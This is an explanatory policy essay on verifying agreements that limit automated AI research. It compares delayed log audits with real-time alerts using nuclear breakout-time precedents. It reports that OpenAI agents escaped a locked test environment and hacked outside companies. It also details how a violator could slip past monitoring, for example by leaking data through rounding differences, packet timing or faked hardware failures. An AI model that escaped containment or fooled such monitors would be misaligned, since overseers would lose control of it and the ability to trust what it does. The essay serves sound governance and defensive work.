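# Delayed audit or real-time verification for agreements limiting automated AI research

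## What is being checked, and why the timing of the check matters

In automated AI research, AI agents do most of the work of improving AI systems, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. An agent here is an AI model that can operate a computer and pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Several proposals would have states, above all the United States and China, agree to limit such research. Such an agreement needs verification, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines in general terms as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Negotiators would also have to decide how quickly verification should work. Inspectors could read stored records weeks after the event, or instruments could report continuously and raise an alarm within minutes.

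Most AI research is a loop. Someone proposes a change to how a model learns, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, compares them, and drops the idea or tries it at a larger size. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

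Agents have gone furthest on the engineering side. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. In a demonstration that Anthropic published in April, agents also did some of the scientific work. They received an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and proposed and tested their own hypotheses. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents used a total of about 800 hours of working time and some $18,000 of computing. The cost may matter more to an inspector than the score, because such a small sum would be hard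 to spot in the accounts of a large AI company.

The case for limits rests on two worries that Toner and colleagues describe: people see and understand less of the research as agents do more of it, and they have less time to react to the results if progress speeds up. Workshop participants disagreed widely on whether progress would accelerate or level off, but most thought the extreme scenarios plausible enough to prepare for.

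### The July 2026 statement

The present debate took shape on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement's site listed 1,171 signatories early on, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

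The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a tally that puts the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, so the statement's weight comes more from who signed it than from how many did. Mowshowitz also stresses that the statement asks for preparation and does not call for changing the pace of development now.

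The text doesn't specify what pacing would involve or how anyone would check it. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call the term vague in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. They propose setting thresholds for the research activities most likely to cause severe harm. Once a company crosses one, its computing power and staff would be redirected toward spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. IFP notes that AI might still improve much faster under this approach than it does today. Governments have moved more slowly. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel lets them talk when something goes wrong but does not limit research.

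### What an agreement might limit

One option is to check the share of computing power that a company uses for capability research, meaning experiments intended to make models more capable, rather than for serving customers or testing safety. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a commentary in favor of placing inspectors inside AI companies, suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each is for. They would also track how much computing power goes to internal inference (running finished models for the company's own purposes). The share is averaged over some period, so a company would exceed a limit on it gradually. Honest people could also disagree about how to classify a job, since a method that makes a model safer may make it more capable too.

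A different rule would target research that agents do unsupervised. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) takes up an earlier call by international scientists for a red line against any AI system improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It also acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who approved four hundred requests a day, too many to review properly, would still formally comply. AI Frontiers offers versions that an inspector could check more easily, such as a limit on how long agents may work alone, or a ban on agents starting training runs or authorizing model releases.

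States could also restrict new training runs. They could forbid runs above a certain amount of computation, or designate inference-only data centers, which may run approved models but not train new ones. They could also limit post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's particular skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogs 28 possible mechanisms, gives the example of capping code at 5% of a model's training data, which would limit the model's skill at AI research.

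A large training run is the most conspicuous of these activities because it uses so many chips. Small experiments can use very few. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight high-end AI chips provide. Many such ideas fail at a larger scale, and testing them there takes far more hardware. A ban on large runs would therefore leave a violator free to collect promising ideas, and would mainly make it harder to find out which of them work.

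### One violation, from start to response

Checking any of these rules depends on several kinds of records and signals. A log is a running record, kept by software, of what happened on a machine, including which job started, when, on how many chips and at whose request. AI companies already keep many logs, and AI Frontiers mentions experiment logs, submitted jobs and even employees' screens and keystrokes. An audit is an outsider's review of such records, and a delayed audit takes place at intervals, after the activity. A log's owner can hand over a hash commitment when the log is fresh to show later that nobody has rewritten it. The commitment is a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone alters the log, but it doesn't protect against entries that were false from the start. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about what it is or what it ran, which a distant party can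 check. Scher also lists a human counterpart, in which five or more employees from different divisions sign a declaration that no forbidden research is under way. An alert is an automatic message sent while the activity is still in progress, when a measurement breaks a rule or a signal stops.

Suppose an agreement forbids agents from starting training runs without a named person's approval, and a company breaks the rule with its government's quiet consent. The violation starts on a Monday, when the company sets two thousand agents to search for better training methods, using chips it has declared as serving customers.

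The first recorded trace appears within seconds, when the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, writes an entry in its log. The building's power draw may also change, since training loads the chips in a different pattern from answering customers' questions. At this point, all of the evidence is still inside the company.

Detection occurs when another party first sees a sign of a violation. Under delayed audit, this happens when an inspector opens the relevant records and notices something odd. Under continuous monitoring, it happens when an alert arrives. Both methods may rely on the same log entry, but under delayed audit the entry goes unread for longer.

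Inspectors must confirm any sign of a violation, because someone may have mislabeled the job, a sensor may be faulty, or a permitted safety experiment may look like a forbidden one from outside. They ask the company for an explanation, interview staff and may use recomputation, which means rerunning a sampled job on trusted hardware to check whether it was what its owner declared. A company that broke the agreement has an incentive to delay this process.

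The finding then goes to governments, which must decide whether to believe the inspectors, whether to go public and what to demand. Better sensors do little to speed up these political decisions. The response, an action that stops the violation, comes only afterwards. The host government might order the chips switched off. If it refuses, other states have harsher options, and AI Frontiers lists export controls, sabotage of key suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. Export controls would do little about chips the violator already has.

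### The timeliness test

Three clocks measure this sequence. Detection time runs from the start of the violation to the first sign that reaches another party. Confirmation time is how long it takes to establish that the sign is real. Response time runs from confirmation to the action that stops the violation, and so includes the political decision. Against their sum stands breakout time, the time from the start of the violation to a result that other parties can no longer undo. The idea comes from nuclear agreements, where the result in question is enough material for a bomb. In AI it might be a model that its owner has copied to places nobody else can reach, or a training method that several people now carry in their heads. A check is timely when

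**detection time + confirmation time + response time < breakout time.**

To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and need five days to read the records. A violator who knows the schedule will start just after a visit, so the relevant detection time is the worst case, 35 days. In this example, a real-time alert takes one day to reach someone who reads it, and everything after detection takes equally long under both systems.

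| | Audit every 30 days | Automatic alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 35 days | 1 day |
| Confirmation time | 14 days | 14 days |
| Response time | 21 days | 21 days |
| Total | 70 days | 36 days |

If breakout takes 90 days, both systems are timely and the alerts add nothing essential. If it takes 50 days, only the alerts are timely. If it takes 30 days, neither system is timely, and better sensors would not help, because confirmation and response alone take 35 days. Faster detection makes the difference only when breakout time falls between the two systems' total times for detection, confirmation and response.

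Breakout time would shrink as research speeds up. Forecasters express the speed as an acceleration multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary AI progress made in one calendar week, and their estimates differ widely. A result that needs 26 weeks of ordinary progress takes half a year at a multiplier of one and a little over five weeks at a multiplier of five, which is almost the same as the total for automatic alerts in the table.

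The sum also assumes that the check finds the violation. A covert project, which uses computing hardware never declared to inspectors, produces no logs they can read and triggers no alerts. Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest part of the problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to do most of the work of finding them. Detection time for such a project depends on espionage and luck, and shortening the time between audits would not directly change it.

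### Why a late check may still deter

A check that comes too late for other states to stop a violation can still deter one. A government that expects others to find out will weigh what it stands to gain against the consequences, such as sanctions, the loss of chip supplies, the collapse of the agreement, and aggrieved rivals resuming their own research. Similarly, tax offices audit returns long after the money has been spent, but the prospect of an audit still gives people a reason to declare their income.

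Scher estimates that legal penalties under a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies mostly to people and companies who fear their own country's courts and investors, and a secret government project has little to fear from either.

The tax comparison fails in one respect, which explains most of the disagreement about timing. A tax office is as powerful when it discovers a fraud as it was when the fraud occurred, but other states may lose their power to punish a violation before they discover it. If the violation yields a lead of a few months, they keep their leverage, and the threat of punishment remains credible even when discovery is late. If it yields systems strong enough to shield their owner from sanctions and sabotage, nobody can punish the violator, and the audit can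 only document what happened. Toner and colleagues describe a version of this second case, in which research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to act in the world. Two experts could agree completely about logs and sensors and still disagree about timing, because they expect different things of automated research and of governments.

Late verification does harm even if nobody cheats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification helps countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are keeping theirs. A state that expects to learn of a breach only after breakout has little such confidence, and it may start a secret project as insurance.

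This leaves three positions on how to design the checks. Supporters of delayed audit argue that sealed records make eventual discovery likely enough to deter states from cheating, and that this approach costs less and exposes fewer secrets than continuous monitoring. Supporters of continuous monitoring reply that agents could reach an irreversible result between two audits, so violations must be detected while they can still be stopped. Others would lengthen breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach such a result, by capping the computing power or agent labor it could use in a given period, so that even a slow check would come soon enough.

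## Breakout time and timely detection in nuclear agreements

All three positions depend on an estimate of breakout time, and nuclear inspectors have decades of experience making such estimates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that states do not turn material from civilian nuclear programs into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. To decide how often to inspect, the agency estimates how long a state would need to make a bomb from the material it already holds.

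### From a bomb's worth of material to an inspection schedule

The legal basis is INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's early-1970s model text for agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. The paragraph does not quantify "timely" or "significant".

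The numbers are in the *Safeguards Glossary*, which the IAEA published in 2001 and later revised. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

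Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates it by assuming that the necessary plants already exist, the staff have practiced on substitute materials, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are built and tested. The agency's rule is that detection time should roughly match conversion time.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
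|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another compound | the same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Each goal is based on the conversion time beside it. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, so a state has to dissolve it behind heavy shielding and separate the plutonium, which takes up to three months. Low-enriched uranium needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which can take up to a year. The IAEA set each goal at the slow end of the conversion range or slightly beyond it. By the agency's own figures, a state that took bomb-grade metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts about three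 weeks before the next one.

The goals therefore look like a compromise between what physics requires and what states will tolerate. INFCIRC/153 also obliges the IAEA to avoid hampering a country's industry, to protect commercial secrets and to ask for no more information than it needs. The IAEA may also inspect a country less often if it has concluded that the country has no hidden nuclear activity.

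Inspectors also need to decide how likely a check of the material accounts should be to catch a missing significant quantity. The glossary gives two standard settings, 90% and 20%. The chance of a false alarm is usually set at 5% or less, because staff must investigate every alarm. The one-month, three-month and one-year goals apply to a state that takes a bomb's worth at once. To catch a state that removes a little at a time, inspectors periodically take stock and compare the amount they measure with the amount that should be present.

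### A year's warning in the 2015 Iran deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with six world powers in 2015, limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Its negotiators worked backward from a breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough bomb-grade material for a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, the limits were meant to keep that time at 12 months or longer for more than a decade.

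Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium is about 90%. Centrifuges raise the uranium-235 share by spinning uranium in gas form, so that the heavier atoms drift outward. As the physics primer *SWU for You and Me* (2009) explains, a single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, however long it runs. Plants therefore link many centrifuges so that each stage feeds slightly richer gas to the next.

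Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The Washington Institute, a think tank, puts the work needed to get from natural uranium to one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium at about 5,000 units. It credits Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, with 0.75 to 1 unit a year. The deal allowed Iran to run 5,060 of them. At the higher rate:

**5,000 units ÷ (5,060 centrifuges × 1 unit a year) ≈ 0.99 years**

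At the lower rate, the answer is about 16 months. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives results for other numbers of centrifuges and for a state that starts from low-enriched uranium instead.

| IR-1 centrifuges in use | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from low-enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
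| 6,104 (the number Iran could keep installed) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (the number Iran could run) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

The figures in the right-hand column are about a quarter of those in the middle one because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. In natural uranium, there are about 140 heavier atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.5% enrichment, which is typical of reactor fuel, there are only about 28, so a state with plenty of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the enrichment work.

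This is why the deal also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. The gas is roughly two-thirds uranium by weight, so 300 kg of it contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran would have had to produce the rest from natural uranium. Without this cap, the limit on centrifuges would have provided less than three months.

The calculation leaves out centrifuges in storage. Iran had taken thousands out of service but kept them intact, and the Belfer Center at Harvard judged it plausible that Iran could reinstall them all within 45 days. With 15,000 IR-1s running, breakout from natural uranium would take three months or less. Reinstallation and enrichment together would therefore take four or five months instead of twelve. However, inspectors would probably have seen the reinstallation begin, which would have given warning before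 any enrichment started.

If inspectors had noticed a violation within a month, other states would have had about eleven months to confirm it and respond. Most of that margin came from the limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks. Without them, at the 2015 level of 9,000 centrifuges and with ample low-enriched uranium, even instant detection would have left less than two months.

### What instruments measured and what inspectors checked

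The deal combined continuous measurement with inspectors' visits. At Natanz, the only plant where Iran could enrich uranium, a device on the pipes measured the enrichment level of the gas around the clock. Electronic seals registered tampering, and cameras watched the stored centrifuges and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Inspectors weighed stocks, counted machines, took samples and wiped surfaces for traces of uranium. They could ask to enter Natanz every day.

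The instruments took measurements continuously but sent their readings only to rooms that the IAEA used inside the Iranian sites, where inspectors collected them. Detection time therefore still depended on how often inspectors visited. The combination of instruments and inspections worked because the visits were frequent and the instruments covered the hours in between.

Iran withdrew from this arrangement in stages. From February 2021 it refused to hand over recordings from the deal's cameras, though under a temporary agreement the cameras kept running and the recordings stayed in Iran. Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warning that this was seriously compromising the agency's "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of what is where. The temporary agreement collapsed in 2022 and Iran took the cameras down. For over a year Iran had held something close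 to a sealed log awaiting a delayed audit, but inspectors never saw the recordings. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), Grossi still could not give a figure for Iran's centrifuges, because inspectors had not entered the workshops since February 2021.

### From a year to days, and then to no inspections

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By late February 2020 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks Iran's program, estimated breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6.

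Iran then shortened its breakout time by expanding its enrichment capacity and enriching its uranium stock further. It installed newer centrifuges, which the Washington Institute rates at 3 to 5 units of work a year, against about 1 for the IR-1. By September 2022 the machines in operation could do about 16,600 units a year, more than three times what the deal had allowed. That alone would have cut breakout from natural uranium to under four months. The stock mattered even more, because in 2021 Iran had started enriching to 60%, a level at which nearly all the work of reaching weapons grade is done. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran needed about 12 days to make enough material for one bomb. By then, Iran could have produced that material within the month that the IAEA's goal allows between checks.

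On June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60% enrichment, that amount would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA stopped its inspections that day and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency reminded Iran at the end of July that the timely detection goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that a check was overdue.

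Inspectors had returned to most of the undamaged sites by February 2026, but to none of the bombed ones. New American and Israeli attacks that month stopped their work again, and since then they have inspected only the Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments complained at the agency's November board meeting that it had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The return of UN sanctions in September 2025, under the deal's "snapback" clause, has not reopened the sites.

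Satellite pictures have shown the IAEA regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and activity at the bombed enrichment plants. But without access to the plants, the agency cannot confirm the purpose of the work there, and confirmation is the second step in the timeliness test.

### Sites that inspectors did not know about

The one-month goal applies to material that a state has declared. Work that states hid from the start has gone unseen for much longer.

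Iraq began a secret enrichment program in the early 1980s, and inspectors uncovered it in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The program went undetected for about nine years, even though some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research center that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors examined the material Iraq declared and had little authority to look elsewhere.

Iraq also tried to exploit the interval between inspections. According to *SWU for You and Me*, enough highly enriched and nearly highly enriched uranium fuel to make at least one bomb had survived Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. Inspectors checked this fuel roughly twice a year. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to extract the uranium for a weapon. Inspectors learned of the program only after the bombing campaign of January 1991 had ended it.

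An Iranian exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002. The following year, Iran acknowledged to the IAEA that it had been developing centrifuges for 18 years. A second plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow, became public in September 2009 after about three years of construction, though Western intelligence services had known of it earlier. The IAEA has also spent years asking about traces of uranium at other undeclared sites in Iran. The work that left them largely dates from before 2004, and the agency took up most of these cases about fifteen years later.

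When inspectors first arrived in North Korea in 1992, laboratory analysis showed within months that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, starting about three years earlier. Enrichment was harder to find and took longer to confirm. American officials accused North Korea of a secret enrichment program in 2002, but nobody outside the country saw an enrichment plant until November 2010, when North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges.

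If anything, these cases overstate the success of detection, since they include only programs that somebody eventually found. The inspection interval had little to do with the outcome, because detection came mostly through war, defectors, spies and a government's own decision to reveal a plant. Monthly visits to Tuwaitha would not have let inspectors into buildings they had no right to enter.

In response, the IAEA began a reform program in 1993 that led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA also traces the steps by which a state could acquire enough material for a bomb, including steps at undeclared sites. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA reports that it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no hidden nuclear work until Iran resumes applying it.

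### Objections to breakout time

While negotiations were still going on, the Foreign Policy Research Institute published a critique of the one-year target (FPRI 2015). The institute called breakout time convenient shorthand but denied that it marks a meaningful threshold. Critics of breakout time usually make three complaints.

The first concerns secret sites. A government that wanted a bomb would be unlikely to build it at a plant full of cameras, so a figure for Natanz may describe the least likely route. Supporters of the deal could answer that a hidden plant has to get uranium and centrifuges from somewhere. The deal therefore put the production of certain centrifuge parts under monitoring for 20 years and uranium ore for 25, as a chart by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) shows. A violator would have had to evade inspectors at several stages of production. This answer holds only while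 the monitoring lasts. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Critics also point out that a state with enough weapon-grade uranium must still turn the gas into metal, shape it, assemble the device and find a way to deliver it, and that it may want several bombs before it risks discovery. Breakout time therefore understates how long other countries have before they face a usable arsenal. But enrichment is the last stage that needs a large plant. The remaining work can be done in ordinary buildings that inspectors might never find, so a government that waits for signs of assembly may not get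 any. It therefore seems justified to be cautious and measure only the time needed to produce the material.

A third complaint is that a single breakout estimate is more precise than its inputs allow. Centrifuges vary in performance, stored ones can return to service, and analysts use different amounts of uranium as the threshold. The Institute for Science and International Security uses 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than the IAEA's significant quantity. These are good reasons to distrust a difference of a few weeks, but they do not affect the comparison between a year and 12 days. Negotiators could still use the formula to see how much warning time they would lose by allowing an extra thousand centrifuges.

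Even perfect knowledge of breakout time would not determine how other states respond to a violation. North Korea openly removed inspectors' seals and expelled the inspectors in December 2002. Other states knew immediately, but their response did not prevent it from testing a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The strategist Fred Iklé had raised the problem of how to respond to a detected violation in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?"

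### What carries over to AI research

Drafters of an AI agreement could follow the IAEA's procedure by choosing the result they most want to prevent, working out the fastest route for a well-prepared violator, and basing the inspection interval on how long that route takes. They could estimate breakout time much as it was estimated for Iran, by dividing the remaining work by the capacity to do it. AI chips and the agents that run on them correspond to centrifuges. Trained models and research findings correspond to enriched uranium, since a company that has a strong model has already done much of the work. A limit on chips alone could therefore be inadequate, just as a limit on centrifuges would have been without the cap on the uranium stockpile.

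Stocks of knowledge are much harder to reduce than stocks of uranium. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, but researchers who hand over their notes still know the method. Material accounting also works for uranium because a theft leaves a gap in the inventory. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing.

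The more basic difficulty is that AI research has no agreed significant quantity. The figure of 8 kg of plutonium rests on physics, and every state can check it. Nobody has established how much research, computation or progress would let a violator reach a result that others cannot undo. A threshold in computing power would be the easiest to measure, but Scher's estimate for small experiments suggests that a violator could make real progress far below any practical threshold. A test of AI capabilities would come closer to measuring what governments fear, but the violator could withhold its best model. The device at Natanz measured the enrichment of the gas, but no instrument can measure how close a research program is to breakout. The monitoring hardware proposed for data centers would measure computation, power or network traffic instead.

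Agreements limiting automated AI research also lack a constant conversion time. The IAEA revised many definitions in the 2022 edition of its glossary but kept the conversion times from the 2001 edition. Iran's breakout time did change a great deal, but this was because Iran added centrifuges and nuclear material, which inspectors could count for most of that period. AI agents that improve AI could speed up their own work, which centrifuges cannot do, so the time needed for a given result could shrink during a violation.

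Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a violator needs the equivalent of 52 weeks of ordinary progress and its agents start at an acceleration multiplier of two. If the multiplier stays there, breakout takes 26 weeks. If it doubles every ten weeks, breakout takes about 15, and an agreement that based its audit interval on the 26-week figure would allow 11 weeks too many. Inspectors might not find out which figure was right until they read the logs. The drafters would need a rule for shortening the interval as AI improves, and the best evidence for applying it would come from the companies under inspection.

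## The case for auditing logs after the fact

Inspectors who reach a data center late can still read records of what its machines did months earlier, provided that nobody could alter or delete those records in the meantime. Supporters of delayed audit therefore argue that inspectors would likely discover violations, unlike at a nuclear plant, where the uranium may be gone by the time they arrive. Supporters add that the owner discloses only the few records that inspectors ask for, and that the recording equipment can be installed in existing data centers.

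### Snapshots of models in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version of the idea for large training runs. During training, chips repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Software built into each chip would copy the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days. The owner would store the copy, and the chip would store a hash commitment to it. The timing would be random so that the owner could not predict it and swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

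The owner would also keep a transcript of each run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. Shavit thought it plausible, but had not proved, that nobody could forge a transcript ending in weights that matched the hash.

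A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them to catch it. Shavit considered a run of 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times the computation used to train GPT-3, in a hypothetical world with ten million chips. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

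Small runs are much harder to catch. For an owner with 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates that inspectors would need 60 chip checks a year to catch a run 400 times the size of GPT-3's, but more than 24,000 to catch one the size of GPT-3's. Automated AI research is largely small experiments and finished models working as agents, so most of it would escape this scheme. The 30 days also begin only when the run ends, although Shavit notes that inspectors could set a lower threshold and catch a run midway. The scheme also needed security features that many chips already in use did not have.

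### Fingerprints of the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes moving the recording from the chips to the cables, leaving the chips unchanged. Network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing through, would be placed on every link between a data center and the outside world. The taps are meant to stop a violator from getting results out unnoticed, though it could still compute in secret.

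Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a full audit procedure built around such taps. The hardest violation the procedure is meant to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. The company running two thousand agents on chips declared for customers would be committing this violation.

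The agents receive instructions and send findings over tapped cables. The tap cuts the data into segments without interpreting it, computes a hash of each segment and sends only the hashes to the verifier, the party that checks compliance. A splitter on the line to the verifier gives the owner an identical copy, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is being sent. The owner stores the full data and records which hashes belong to which file or answer.

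The two sides have to agree on how much data goes into one hash. If a hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean rerunning a month of work. If it covered only a word or two, the verifier could hash millions of likely phrases and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least ten tokens per hash. Tokens are the word fragments that language models produce.

A violator might also hide messages in the technical details of the traffic, such as the connection numbers that computers choose freely or the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device replaces the freely chosen values with random numbers that both sides help generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

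Storing the data looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assumed a data center with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with every token sent in its own 200-byte wrapper. A year of output would then fill about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. These assumptions are deliberately wasteful, and better data handling could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

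### From a hash to a verdict

Cankaya sums up the procedure as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner must produce the data behind them. The data goes into a sealed environment in the owner's building, connected to the outside only by a few tightly controlled lines. The owner, the verifier and a third party each supply their own computers for this environment, so that nobody has to trust anyone else's.

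Each set of computers checks that the data matches the hash, then reruns the computation with the declared model, inputs and settings. Ordinary AI chips can do this work even if nobody trusts them, because the computer in charge never sends them the output that the owner claimed. A tampered chip therefore can't copy that output and can only pass by doing the calculation. Screening software, possibly an AI agent, then judges whether the job was allowed. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and if they find nothing wrong, it contains little more than the list of hashes they checked.

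The company with the two thousand agents now has no good option. If it withholds the data, it fails the challenge. If it invents a customer conversation, the conversation will not match the hash. If it hands over the real data but names the wrong model, the rerun will probably produce a different output and prompt an investigation. If it answers truthfully, the screening software will read the agents' instructions.

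Delay even has an advantage, because inspectors can re-examine old records with better software. A violator therefore has to fool both the tools inspectors have today and those they may have in two years.

The procedure depends on exact reruns. AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which is sometimes enough to change a word in the output. If the verifier tolerates small mismatches, the owner can use them to smuggle information out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can leak under the best published method of checking inexact reruns. If a data center with 200,000 chips ran at full capacity and the violator controlled every output, it could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days.

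Cankaya would fix this by having the owner record everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was split between chips and how many requests each chip handled at once. Exact reruns would then leave the owner almost no room to hide anything in the outputs. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that limits how much information the outputs could leak. The better a permitted computation predicts each output, the less room that output has for the results of a secret computation.

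Slow leaks matter more for research than for finished models. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a violator could send about 1,000 bits a day just by timing fake hardware failures. At that rate a large model would never get out, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take about 80 days. They leave such small but valuable leaks to future work.

Nobody has yet built the whole system. Cankaya aims for one that can be deployed in weeks or months and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The design relies on guards and sensors to ensure that the tapped cables are the only way for data to leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by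 David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools are not ready today. On that view, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down, and the tools would later allow them to reopen.

### Reports every two weeks

Companies could start sooner with their own logs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report what they use their computing power for and let outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the computing power they can see was used as reported, and that the company has none beyond it.

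Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out the details a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under their proposal, the company logs every job's chip-hours, chip type, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also includes the code, the data, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. An auditor could trace this chain back to see whether a person started it, which a rule against unsupervised research would require.

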